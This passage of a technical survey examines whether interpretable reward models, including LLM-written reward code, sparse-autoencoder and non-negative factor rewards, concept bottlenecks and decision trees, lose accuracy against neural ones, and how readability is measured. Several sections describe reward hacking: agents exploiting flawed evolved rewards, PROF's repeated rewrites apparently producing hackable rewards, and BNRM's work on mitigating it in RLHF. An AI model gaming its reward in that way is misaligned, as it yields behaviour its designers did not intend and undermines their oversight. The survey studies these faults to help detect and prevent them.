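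Sapora and colleagues say that GRACE matches or outperforms the baselines with less data, but they do not state how many demonstrations it received on these four tasks. GAIL's return on Walker rose from 790 with 10 demonstrations to 1,982 with 200, so the reward code had a large advantage if GRACE also received only 10, and roughly none if it received 200.

They think GRACE struggled on Humanoid because the language model had trouble reasoning in text about the long list of numbers that makes up the robot's state. On the smaller robots, the model wrote its own diagnostic code to compare the average and spread of each feature in expert and non-expert states. The printed Hopper reward reflects these comparisons. It adds and subtracts multiples of nine features, most of them cut off at zero, and gives the largest bonus to positive values of feature 5. In the standard version of the task, that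 feature is the robot's forward speed, which is also the main term of the true reward.

GRACE had no description of the features, so its search probably found this term from the data. But these tasks are among the most widely used in reinforcement learning, and their reward functions may well have been in the training data of GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder, so a less familiar robot would be a stronger test.

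### BabyAI and Android

BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues used 20 levels, three of which they designed themselves in case the language model had seen the others. GRACE had 8 expert trajectories per level and GAIL had 2,000. The table shows the share of successful episodes for some levels.

| Level | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
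|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Open a door by its location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One policy for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

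GRACE did better than GAIL on 16 of the 20 levels and tied on the other four. With only 8 trajectories, GAIL scored close to zero on most levels.

However, the two reward models had different inputs. GRACE's code read the grid as an array listing the type, colour and direction of the object in each cell, while GAIL's reward model, a small vision-language model, had to infer this information from an image. A network that read the same array might have needed far fewer demonstrations, but Sapora and colleagues did not train one. The gap between 8 and 2,000 demonstrations therefore combines the benefits of code, a prepared input and any prior knowledge the language model had of such grids.

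GRACE's rewards sometimes produced better agents than the true reward did. BabyAI gives a reward only at the end of a successful episode, while the evolved code also rewards the agent for getting closer to its target, a form of shaping.

Results on the new levels are less encouraging. On two of them, almost no agents succeeded even when trained with the true reward, so they can't be used to distinguish good reward models from bad ones. On the third, where the agent must find a key, note its colour and open the matching door, GRACE reached 0.35, compared with 0.79 for the true reward.

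Sapora and colleagues also report that, for the two doors, the search often produced rewards that ignored the order in which the agent had to open them. For the sorting task, some programs rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. In both cases every successful demonstration earned a high reward, so the data did not reveal the mistake. Adding one trajectory that opens the doors in the wrong order would fix the first mistake, but somebody has to think of it, or an agent has to open them in the wrong order during training. On BabyAI, GRACE did not add the agent's own trajectories to the data.

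The Android experiment used recordings of people operating the phone's Clock app, 12 for setting a timer and 8 each for starting and pausing the stopwatch, and held back a fifth for testing. The code read a text description of the screen. On held-out recordings, it gave higher rewards to all the expert states than to the negative ones. But the roughly 800 negative trajectories came from other apps, such as Calendar and Settings, so a program that only recognised the Clock app would have got many comparisons right. Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on three clock tasks and report a single averaged learning curve, without a table of success rates.

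### Code from a single demonstration

*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested reward programs for an agent that learns only from recordings, without interacting with the environment. A language model receives a description of the task and of every input and writes several reward functions. PROF then ranks them by how often one expert trajectory earns more than the other recorded trajectories, and more than copies of itself with added random noise. The language model compares the best and worst functions, suggests improvements and rewrites the best one.

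On nine locomotion datasets, agents trained on PROF's reward programs had a total score of 724.8. Expert performance is worth about 100 points per dataset. The same learning algorithm scored 692.4 with the true reward and 588.5 with ORIL, a learned reward that contrasts expert demonstrations with unlabelled trajectories. More than half of the 136-point gap between PROF and ORIL comes from one Hopper dataset, on which PROF scored 108.3 and ORIL 29.7. ORIL was slightly ahead on three of the other eight.

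Code has a real advantage over ORIL in these figures, but again there is more than one possible cause. The language model had a task description that ORIL lacked, and the results for all the other methods come from an earlier paper rather than new runs. SEABO, a simpler method that rewards transitions close to the expert's, scored 713.3 without a language model.

Repeatedly rewriting the reward program did not keep improving the policies. They were best after one round on the locomotion tasks and after two on the harder maze tasks, where they then got worse. Sun and colleagues suggest that further rounds led to reward hacking because the language model has only one expert trajectory to learn from. A program can rank that trajectory above everything else in the data and still reward the wrong behaviour.

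### Code from preferences

In *ICPL* (2024), Yu, Tan and colleagues compared reward programs with neural reward models that learn from preferences. A language model writes six reward functions from a task description and some of the environment's code, and an agent trains on each. A person watches videos of the six agents and picks the best and the worst. The language model then uses these choices and training statistics to write six more functions. Five rounds take 49 comparisons.

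The neural baselines were PrefPPO and PEBBLE, two algorithms from the B-Pref benchmark of Lee and colleagues, and a later method called SURF. Yu and colleagues tested them on nine simulated robotics tasks with 49, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 comparisons, each judged by a program. All methods reached the same score on the two simplest tasks. On most of the other tasks, the baselines failed with 49 comparisons. They improved with more comparisons, but were still noticeably behind ICPL on most tasks with 15,000. Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons for the same performance.

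But the methods used different kinds of comparisons. In ICPL, a person judges fully trained agents, so each answer reflects a whole training run, whereas the baselines learn from pairs of trajectories sampled during training. ICPL also trains 30 agents in each experiment and keeps the best one. Yu and colleagues report each method's highest score from five experiments, so ICPL's figure is the best of 150 trained agents, while a baseline's is the best of five experiments.

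Much of the advantage also comes from what the language model knows before it sees any preferences. On the two simplest tasks, it wrote a working reward without feedback. Yu and colleagues found that rewards for the other tasks improved over the rounds, so the answers did contribute. But the experiment compares a model that has read a task description and the environment's code with networks that start from nothing. It shows that the first approach uses human time far more efficiently, but provides little evidence about how accurate code and networks would be with the same information.

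Work from 2026 has not closed this gap. EARS comes nearest, but its linear reward and its neural baselines had different inputs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested how much the preferences matter when a language model writes the code. They asked the model to write an entire reward function from a description that another model had produced while looking at the true reward's code. On the insulin task that prioritises health, the function's ranking of trajectories agreed with the true ranking at 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the model instead wrote features and answered preference questions from the same description, and EARS fitted the weights, agreement rose to 0.84. On a traffic task in which the reward is just average speed, the directly written function scored 1.00.

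*medR* (2026), a clinical study, similarly found that reward code written directly by language models did worse than a structured reward built from potential functions. With GPT-5, the code scored 0.73 for survival in sepsis but only 0.50 for competence, which suggests that the policy achieved the outcome through inefficient or unsafe treatment. The paper concludes that even strong language models struggle to write rewards for rare clinical events without its framework's structure. This is not independent evidence, because the framework is the paper's own method.

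*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) studies rewards that depend on the past. A robot must visit one office, then another, then return to its start, earning rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stages. The reward model is a small diagram of stages linked by formulas over the robot's position. Whenever the diagram predicts the wrong reward, the algorithm saves that run as a counterexample and infers a new diagram that agrees with all the counterexamples so far. The resulting agents beat standard reinforcement learning, which can't tell from the robot's position which office it has already visited. However, the algorithm has to observe the true reward, and the baselines did not include a neural reward model with memory.

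### Where code does well, and what the search costs

Reward programs have done best when there are few demonstrations or answers to learn from and the task follows a short rule about objects or quantities the program can read directly. A neural network needs many examples to learn that only the red ball matters, while a language model can write that condition after seeing one or two. In Sapora and colleagues' BabyAI experiments, programs evolved from a single demonstration ranked many held-out states correctly, and eight demonstrations were enough for a perfect score.

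Code does worse when the relevant quantities are hard to extract from raw data. Sapora and colleagues' example is "navigate to the cat", where no short program can recognise the cat in an image. They suggest letting the code call a trained object detector, or leaving one difficult term of the reward to a small network. Either would improve accuracy but make part of the reward opaque. They also doubt that GRACE could make good use of very large sets of demonstrations, where GAIL improves most.

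The cost of the search depends mainly on how a method ranks its candidates.

| Method | What ranks the candidates | Search for one task |
|---|---|---|
| LISR | Episode score in the environment | 150 million frames on MuJoCo |
| ICPL | A person's choice among videos | 30 reward functions, one trained agent for each, 49 comparisons |
| GRACE | Separation of expert and other states | About 2,000 language-model calls on MuJoCo |
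| PROF | Return of one expert trajectory against other recordings | 10 to 15 reward functions, no new experience |

GRACE's 2,000 calls match its settings of 100 generations with 20 new programs in each. The search needs less experience in the environment because it can reject a program without training an agent on it. But high fitness on stored states doesn't guarantee a good policy, so GRACE needs the agent's own trajectories on MuJoCo and sometimes an extra round of shaping. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the inefficiency of such methods to treating a complex task as a whole, and proposes dividing it into short stages with a simpler reward for each.

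GAIL makes no language-model calls, and with 200 demonstrations it performed about as well as GRACE on three robots and better on Humanoid. Its neural reward is cheaper in a simulator, where a trained expert can generate 200 demonstrations at almost no cost. But if a person has to provide each demonstration, 2,000 language-model calls may well cost less than 200 recordings.

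## Do interpretable reward models for language models lose accuracy?

When developers train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, the reward model is usually a language model with billions of parameters. It takes a prompt and a response as input, and each of its layers turns the text into lists of numbers called activations. The last step multiplies each activation at the end of the response by a weight and adds up the results:

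$$r = w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d.$$

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes this as the typical design and lists poor interpretability among the weaknesses of single-number rewards.

The formula has the same form as the drone's, but the numbers it adds up don't have names. Interpretable versions keep most of the large network and change only the last step, so that it sums features a person can name. VisionReward did this for images, using answers to yes/no questions as features. Three designs from 2025 and 2026 do it for text.

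### Sparse features

SARM (Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model) gets its features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a much longer list $z$ that is almost entirely zeros:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and $b$ so that the reconstruction $\hat x$ comes close to $x$. An entry of $z$ often responds to one recognisable theme.

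Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Meta's Llama 3 models, using 50 million passages of web text. They then removed the layers above the middle, attached the autoencoder's encoder with its weights frozen, and trained the remaining Llama layers and one weight per feature on preference data with the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward is $r = \sum_i w_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are nonzero for any response.

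GPT-4o named the features based on texts that activated them. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of about +0.0008, and one for harmful advice has a weight of about −0.0009. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety feature by a constant, rewards for good answers to safety prompts rose and other rewards barely changed.

The accuracy scores come from *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five areas, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. In the sixth, Ties, each question has several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The Ties score also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gaps among the right ones. The overall score is the plain average of the six areas.

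A SARM built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, cut to 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6. The closest opaque model in the comparison, Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2, scored 71.8. Its developers apparently trained it on the same Skywork preference data, but Zhang and colleagues did not train it themselves and took its score from the public leaderboard.

The lead of 1.8 points is small for a benchmark of this size, since the standard error of one model's overall score is about 1.2 points. More than two thirds of the lead comes from Ties, which has only 102 prompts. On the other five areas, SARM leads by 0.7 points on average. The size of the lead also depends on the baseline, since the *RewardBench 2* paper lists the Skywork model without the "v0.2" label at 73.1, compared with 73.8 for SARM.

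Training data can matter much more than the form of the last step. In the same table, a newer Skywork model of the same size, trained on a different collection of preferences, scored 84.1. The two SARMs built on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 62.5 and 64.2, while a newer Skywork model built on a Llama of that size scored 74.7. The gap of more than ten points could come from the data, the SARM design or both.

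A like-for-like test would train the same shortened Llama on the same data with an ordinary last step. Zhang and colleagues report a similar test, in which a randomly initialised layer of the same size replaced the autoencoder. That model scored 68.4, so the autoencoder's features were better than a random starting point. But an ordinary reward model has no such layer, so the test doesn't show how one would have scored.

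Their tests on the smaller Llama are more informative about how much sparsity reduces accuracy. Increasing the number of nonzero features from 48 to 240 raised the score only from 62.0 to 62.9, so limiting each reward to a sum of fewer features reduced accuracy only slightly, at least within that range.

### Non-negative factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained opaque baselines themselves, on the same data and the same starting models. Their model, BNRM, computes

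$$r = \sum_{k} \theta_k\,\Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\ \Phi_k \ge 0,$$

where $\theta_k$ is how strongly the response activates factor $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is a weight shared by all responses. There are 1,024 factors. BNRM treats each $\theta_k$ and $\Phi_k$ as a probability distribution instead of a single number, and training minimises

$$-\log P(\text{observed preference}) + \eta\,\big(\text{KL}_\theta + \text{KL}_\Phi\big),$$

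with the first term averaged over those distributions. The two KL terms measure how far the distributions are from a prior that favours values near zero. A small $\eta$ of 0.00001 keeps this penalty weak.

Because nothing in the sum can be negative, BNRM can't penalise a bad response, only give it less of the reward that other factors add. One odd result is factor 343, which has one of the 20 highest weights even though GPT-5 described it as a sign of mishandled safety and poor answers. The factor was very active when a model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, so it raised the reward for that refusal.

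The table shows preference accuracy on 8,000 held-out pairs for two of Google's small Gemma models. The "best variant" is the most accurate of seven modified opaque models, such as an average of three reward models.

| Starting model and training pairs | Plain opaque model | Best opaque variant | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 68.8% | 71.6% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 72.1% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
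| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 74.5% | 75.8% | 77.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 76.6% | 78.9% | 78.8% |

BNRM beat the plain model by 2.2 to 5.4 points, well outside the sampling error of about half a point. Its lead over the best variant was smaller, and with ten times more data that lead shrank from 2.6 points to 0.8 on the first Gemma and disappeared on the second. The analysis of Dziugaite and colleagues would predict this if the constraints help mainly by reducing overfitting.

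Duan and colleagues also used a learning rate five times higher for BNRM than for the opaque models, and they don't report testing the plain model at the higher rate. Part of BNRM's lead may therefore come from faster training. The same difference could explain their finding that BNRM with 1,000 training pairs matched the plain model with 20,000 on the first version of RewardBench. With a batch size of 24 and two passes through the data, 1,000 pairs give only about 83 updates, so the plain model may have hardly changed at its lower learning rate.

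With a quarter of the training labels flipped, BNRM again beat the plain model every time. But the best of three opaque variants beat BNRM in two of the four settings, so the results only partly support the idea that noisy labels favour constrained models.

Duan and colleagues also started from a strong 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and raised its RewardBench score from 93.1 to 93.6. According to their training details, they updated only the last step. The readable sum therefore kept the accuracy of an opaque reward model, which still did most of the computation.

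BNRM was also less biased towards long answers. On test pairs in which the worse response is longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length was 0.123 for BNRM, down from 0.488 for the plain model. But accuracy on these pairs rose by only 2.7 points, to about 36%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Named concepts

The features of SARM and BNRM get their names after training. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, chose the names first. Their model, CB-RM, scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward is

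$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y),$$

where $c_k$ is the score on concept $k$. A network computes the weights $w_k$ from the prompt, so that correctness can count for more in a maths question than in a request for a poem.

To learn the concepts, the model needs labels that state which of two responses is more honest, more readable and so on. Ten labels for every pair would be expensive, so Laguna and colleagues have the training algorithm choose which to request. The best method they tried, expected information gain, estimates how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the model:

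$$\text{gain} = H\big(\text{average prediction}\big) - \text{average of } H\big(\text{prediction}\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the averages run over plausible versions of the model. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative.) Suppose one plausible version gives a 90% chance that the first response is more honest and another gives 10%. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, because the label would show which version is better. If both versions predict 50%, the gain is zero.

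Laguna and colleagues trained CB-RM on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from 17 language models, with concept labels from GPT-4o. Choosing which labels to request by information gain improved concept accuracy faster than choosing at random, while preference accuracy stayed about the same.

The paper's claim that this does not compromise preference accuracy is about how labels are chosen. The experiment compares four ways of choosing labels and includes no opaque model, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the ten-concept bottleneck loses. Laguna and colleagues do report a problem that could affect such a test. When the underlying language model had probably seen UltraFeedback during training, the concept labels brought no further improvement, perhaps because information about the answers had leaked into its activations. To avoid this, they used Llama 2, which Meta released before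 the dataset existed.

### Accuracy and policy training

*RewardBench 2* also tested whether accuracy on its benchmark predicts useful results. In one experiment, each of 113 reward models picked the best of 16 responses written by a fixed language model. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

The link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the trained policy was much weaker in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* used PPO to train the same language model with each of 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tests. The language model scored 54.1 before training. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to give poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that averaged about 60 on the nine tests. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because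 their developers had built them on a different version of Llama from the policy's. The paper concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

By that evidence, SARM's 1.8-point lead would be a poor guide to the quality of the policies it could train, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train any. Duan and colleagues used PPO to train two language models with 8 billion parameters each, and they report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points across eight tests. But the averages they report for the models before training don't match the eight individual scores, which give average gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points.

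Two of the eight tests account for nearly all of the larger gain. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the first model's score rose from 33% to 72%. A reward model is unlikely to teach so many facts, so the language model probably learned to answer in a format the test accepts. On average, BNRM still did better than the five other reward models with this language model, but four of those five did better than BNRM with the second.

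They also compared the first model's answers before and after training. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer in 50% of cases and the original's in 22%. Two human experts, who judged 50 pairs, preferred the trained model's answer 51% of the time and the original's 31%. Training on BNRM therefore seems to improve a model, but these comparisons don't show whether an opaque reward would have improved it more.

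The closest comparison with an opaque reward used no reinforcement learning. A plain reward model and BNRM each picked the best of up to 405 responses, and a separate, larger reward model scored the picks. On the second Gemma model, the plain reward model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses, but the larger model scored its picks lower than BNRM's. This suggests that BNRM is harder to exploit, although the larger model was also an opaque neural network and the learning rates probably differed here too.

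### A readable sum over an unread network

The main objection to all three designs is that only the last step is readable, as with VisionReward. If these models lose no accuracy, that may be because most of their computation is still opaque.

Duan and colleagues respond that an ordinary reward model also ends in a weighted sum, so their constraint hardly limits what the model can express. The large network can still capture complicated preferences, and they cite evidence that language models represent many high-level concepts in a form a weighted sum can recover.

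This explains well why accuracy survives, but it also supports much of the objection. Because the network trains together with the sum, it could in principle put the whole reward into a single factor. If an opaque reward runs from −10 to 10, the network could set $\theta_1$ to that reward plus 10 and every other factor to zero, with $\Phi_1 = 1$. The model would then make exactly the same predictions as the opaque one, and its readable sum would explain nothing. The form of the model allows this extreme case, though the penalty and the training data may prevent it.

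SARM limits the network more because the autoencoder's weights stay frozen while the layers below it train, but those layers can still change what activates each feature. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee features that match concepts people care about.

CB-RM restricts its features the most, since each concept has to agree with labels from outside the model. If people prefer a funnier answer and humour is not among the ten concepts, the model can reward humour only by distorting another concept or by using one that happens to occur with it. This design is therefore the most likely to lose accuracy, and it is the one that Laguna and colleagues did not compare with an opaque model.

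## Are the models that match neural networks still readable?

To show that a readable model sacrifices no accuracy, researchers need evidence that it is as accurate as a neural network and that a person can read it. They usually measure accuracy and take readability for granted. In 2022, for example, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin showed that small decision trees can solve certain mazes perfectly, and concluded that mazes involve no trade-off between interpretability and performance. But each test in these trees compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues ask how anyone can be sure that such trees are interpretable.

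The simplest measure of readability is a model's size, such as its number of leaves, levels or operations. These are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether the parts mean anything to a reader.

Another measure of readability is whether a person can work out the model's output by hand, which the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls simulatability. He distinguishes working out a single output from reading the whole model. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten tests for any one input, but few people would read all 1,023 tests.

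A reward model can pass one test of readability and fail another. The most useful test is whether a person can find a fault in the model before an agent trains on it.

### The PixelCopter formula

Sheikh and colleagues print one reward that LISR evolved for the helicopter game PixelCopter. Its inputs are the helicopter's position and velocity, its distances from the floor and ceiling, the distance to the next block, the positions of that block's top and bottom, and the agent's action. They count 22 operations in the reward, while counting every function call in the printed code gives 25. The networks that compute the Curiosity bonus have 5,634 parameters.

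The table follows the calculation, with $a$ for the action and $h$ for the helicopter's position.

| Step | Calculation | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | The smaller of tan(cos(distance to block)) and cos(distance to ceiling) | −1.56 to 1 |
| $x_1$ | Minus the gap between $a$ and $p$ | 0 or less |
| $q$ | The largest of several quantities, one of which is the constant 1 | 1 or more |
| $x_2$ | $q/10$ if $h$ is negative, otherwise $a^2$ | 0 or more |
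| $z$ | 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Reward | The smaller of $a/10$ and $z$ | 0 or less |

Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ can match only when $a$ is 0, the reward is 0 for any $a$ of 0 or more. A negative $a$ gives $a/10$, so the whole formula reduces to

$$r = \min(a/10,\ 0).$$

The blocks, floor and ceiling have no effect on the reward. If one action has a negative code, the reward is not always 0, but the penalty for that action is the same wherever the helicopter is.

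Sheikh and colleagues say they cannot claim the reward is interpretable, only that it is easier to analyse than a network. They also say it appears to rely on trigonometric transformations of positional variables. The code contains these transformations, but they can't change the result. So although the formula is small and a person can compute it by hand, its meaning is still easy to miss.

Nobody could do the same algebra on a network's 5,634 weights. But this particular fault can be found without reading the model. Computing the reward for a few thousand random states would show that it never changes with the state, and that check works on a network too.

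### Trees and generated code

The number of leaves is also a poor guide to readability. Bewley and colleagues' best aircraft tree has 17 leaves, and the tree that Kalra and Brown trained on the digits 0–9 has 16. Each test in the aircraft tree compares one named quantity with a threshold, so the tree consists of 16 thresholds and 17 rewards. Each of the digit tree's 15 tests uses 784 pixel weights. That makes about 11,800 numbers, roughly twice as many as in the Curiosity networks, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how the tree sorts the digits.

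Bewley and colleagues used their tree to explain a flight that broke the altitude limit, by listing the tests that applied at each of its 20 steps. The reward rose over the first 16 steps as the aircraft closed in on its target, then fell sharply when the aircraft dropped below an altitude of 50. Bewley and colleagues know of no method that could extract such a compact explanation from a neural network.

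They could also trace a reward back to the data. The leaf for low altitude contains 30 steps from four flights. In 49 comparisons, one flight had visited this leaf and the other the neighbouring one, and the simulated teacher always preferred the flight that stayed out of the low-altitude one. If a pilot disagreed with the low reward, an engineer could look up the comparisons that caused it.

It is harder to notice what a tree lacks than what it contains. Because Bewley and colleagues had written the true reward function, they could see that this tree has no test near the ideal distance of 20.

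Reward programs can be much longer. GRACE, a system by Sapora and colleagues, wrote about 220 lines of code to reward an agent for setting a timer on an Android phone. Most of the code extracts numbers from a text description of the screen. A programmer can follow it and find mistakes. For example, the function that works out the requested time returns 60 seconds if the request contains no digits, so an agent asked to "set a timer for half an hour" would apparently earn the full reward for setting a one-minute timer.

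GRACE's reward for the Hopper robot is much shorter but harder to interpret, because its inputs have numbers instead of names. Some of its comments are also wrong. One describes a bonus when feature 0 is negative, but the line adds twice the negative value, which lowers the reward. A later line lowers it by another half of the value's magnitude. A value of −1 therefore lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, although according to the comments the expert's values are typically negative.

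When GRACE wrote one reward for many BabyAI tasks, it built up a library of functions. After about ten generations, it mostly reused these functions instead of writing new ones. Reuse keeps the code shorter, but a reader has to follow calls from one function to another, and a mistake in a shared function can affect many tasks.

### What user studies measure

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to use readable models, though these were policies, not reward models. They first trained differentiable trees on four tasks. They then made each tree readable by keeping only the feature with the largest weight in each test, turning the gradual tests into yes/no tests, and letting each leaf choose a single action. The table shows the average return.

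| Task | Neural network | Differentiable tree | Readable tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 |
| LunarLander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

The differentiable tree matched or beat the network on every task, but a person can't easily read it in that form. On LunarLander, making the tree readable lowered its performance by far more than its lead over the network. On wildfire tracking, the readable tree still did much better than the network. Reward trees have the same problem with their soft and argmax outputs.

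In the user study, 15 people filled in an online questionnaire about three CartPole policies: a readable tree, a list of if-then rules and a network. Silva and colleagues simplified the network by making its weights binary and removing its activation functions, so that people could calculate with it. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states and then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was.

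Participants in Silva and colleagues' study rated the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network, and finished faster with them. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

This supports the belief that small trees are easier to follow than even a simplified network. But the hypotheses were about ratings and speed, not whether participants predicted the right action. CartPole is also a very small task, with four inputs and two actions.

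Rewards pose a further difficulty. A policy gives the action directly, whereas a person who reads a reward has to work out what an agent will do to maximise it. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, warn that people who understand every feature and weight may still be unable to turn them into the best plan. They propose four tests of understanding, all for linear rewards:

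- People describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions.
- They pick the features the robot uses from a list and give them weights.
- They choose the best of several trajectories.
- They demonstrate the behaviour they think is best.

The score for picking features compares a person's answer with the true one. It is the number of correct items divided by the number of distinct items in the two answers combined. An item is a feature or a ranking of two weights. The drone's formula has three items: distance, the low-altitude flag, and the flag's larger weight. Suppose a person names both features and ranks them correctly, but also includes speed, ranked below both. The person's answer has six items, of which three are correct, so the score is 0.5.

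The score for a demonstration is

$$1 - \frac{R(\text{best}) - R(\text{person})}{R(\text{best})}.$$

Dividing the return of the person's flight by that of the best flight works as a score only if returns are positive. If the best drone flight earns −3.0 and the person's flight earns −4.5, the person's score is 1.5, which is above the perfect score of 1 even though the flight was worse. Dividing by the gap between the best flight and a random flight, as Bewley and colleagues do for regret, would avoid this problem.

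*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compares a broad range of explanation techniques in scenarios of varying complexity. Sanneman and Shah expected that showing people the features and weights would work best for simple rewards, and showing them the robot's behaviour would work best for complex ones. If they are right, reading the reward model helps least when the reward is complex, which is also when a neural network is most likely to be needed.

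Partial information about rewards may also not be enough for people to understand an agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson and colleagues tested how well 124 people understood an agent that played a simple strategy game. Some participants saw saliency maps, some saw bars that divide the agent's predicted future reward into types, and some saw both. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than a control group.

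A stricter test is whether an explanation helps people correct the reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes such a study with a real robot arm on a tabletop. In one condition, the robot carries out the behaviour its current reward favours, then asks for new demonstrations. In another, it explains in interpretable terms which features its reward doesn't yet capture well. The researchers learn a new reward from each participant's demonstrations and measure how much true reward the resulting behaviour earns. They expect explanations to lead to more useful demonstrations than watching the robot does. This measure is closer to what a user of a reward tree needs than a rating of how readable the tree looks.

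### Measuring readability without people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues propose two measures that a computer can calculate. They use the time a policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

Neither measure is much use for comparing models if one runs on optimised matrix software and another doesn't, so Kohler and colleagues "unfold" every policy into plain Python that writes out each operation and runs them in sequence. Before unfolding, policies of the same type scored nearly the same even if one had many times more parameters than another. That contradicts user studies in which the size of a tree affected how interpretable people found it.

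One study trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate expert networks on classic control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The policies were linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees that test weighted sums of inputs, and small neural networks. Trees were more interpretable than networks when the measure was the time a policy takes to run, which agrees with earlier user studies. When the measure was the policy's size in bytes, a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because a computer has to store every branch of a tree but follows only one.

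No type of policy offered the best trade-off between interpretability and performance on every task. A small network did best on LunarLander, and a tree did best on Pong. None of the small policies could solve the game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how interpretable the good policies were.

Kohler and colleagues studied only policies, but their method would transfer to rewards quite easily, since a reward model is also a function that a program can unfold and time. It would be particularly useful for language-model rewards such as SARM, because researchers could no longer count only the readable part. SARM's last step adds up at most 192 nonzero features for each response, but the unfolded program would also include the 4.3 billion parameters that compute them.

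The measures would miss other things that matter for rewards. The PixelCopter formula would score worse than $\min(a/10, 0)$, although they are the same function. That is reasonable for a measure of reading effort, but the score can't show that the formula ignores the state. Replacing `altitude` with `s[2]` would improve a program's byte count but make the program harder to understand. Kohler and colleagues also note that programs with loops need more work, because the length of the unfolded program then depends on the state.

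Neither measure tests whether a person can foresee what an agent will do. The linear drone formula is very simple, giving half a point for being close and half a point for having the target in view. A reader still has to work out that an agent can get a higher reward for trailing far behind than for doing the task.

### When is readability worth a weaker policy?

Suppose a readable reward costs a share $c$ of the return that a policy could achieve. Let $q$ be the probability that a reward learned from the available data has a serious fault, $L$ the share of return that the fault would cost, and $h$ the increase in the chance of catching the fault because a person can read the model. If readable and neural rewards are equally likely to have faults, and a person can repair the ones they find, the readable reward is better on average when

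$$q \times L \times h > c.$$

The better aircraft trees lost about 5% of the achievable gain on two tasks and 12% on the third. If a fault would eliminate the entire gain ($L = 1$) and reading the tree raises the chance of catching it by 50 percentage points, the 5% loss is worth accepting when more than 10% of learned rewards have such a fault, and the 12% loss when more than 24% do. If reading the tree raises that chance by only 10 points, the thresholds rise to 50% and 120%, so the 12% loss would never be worth accepting.

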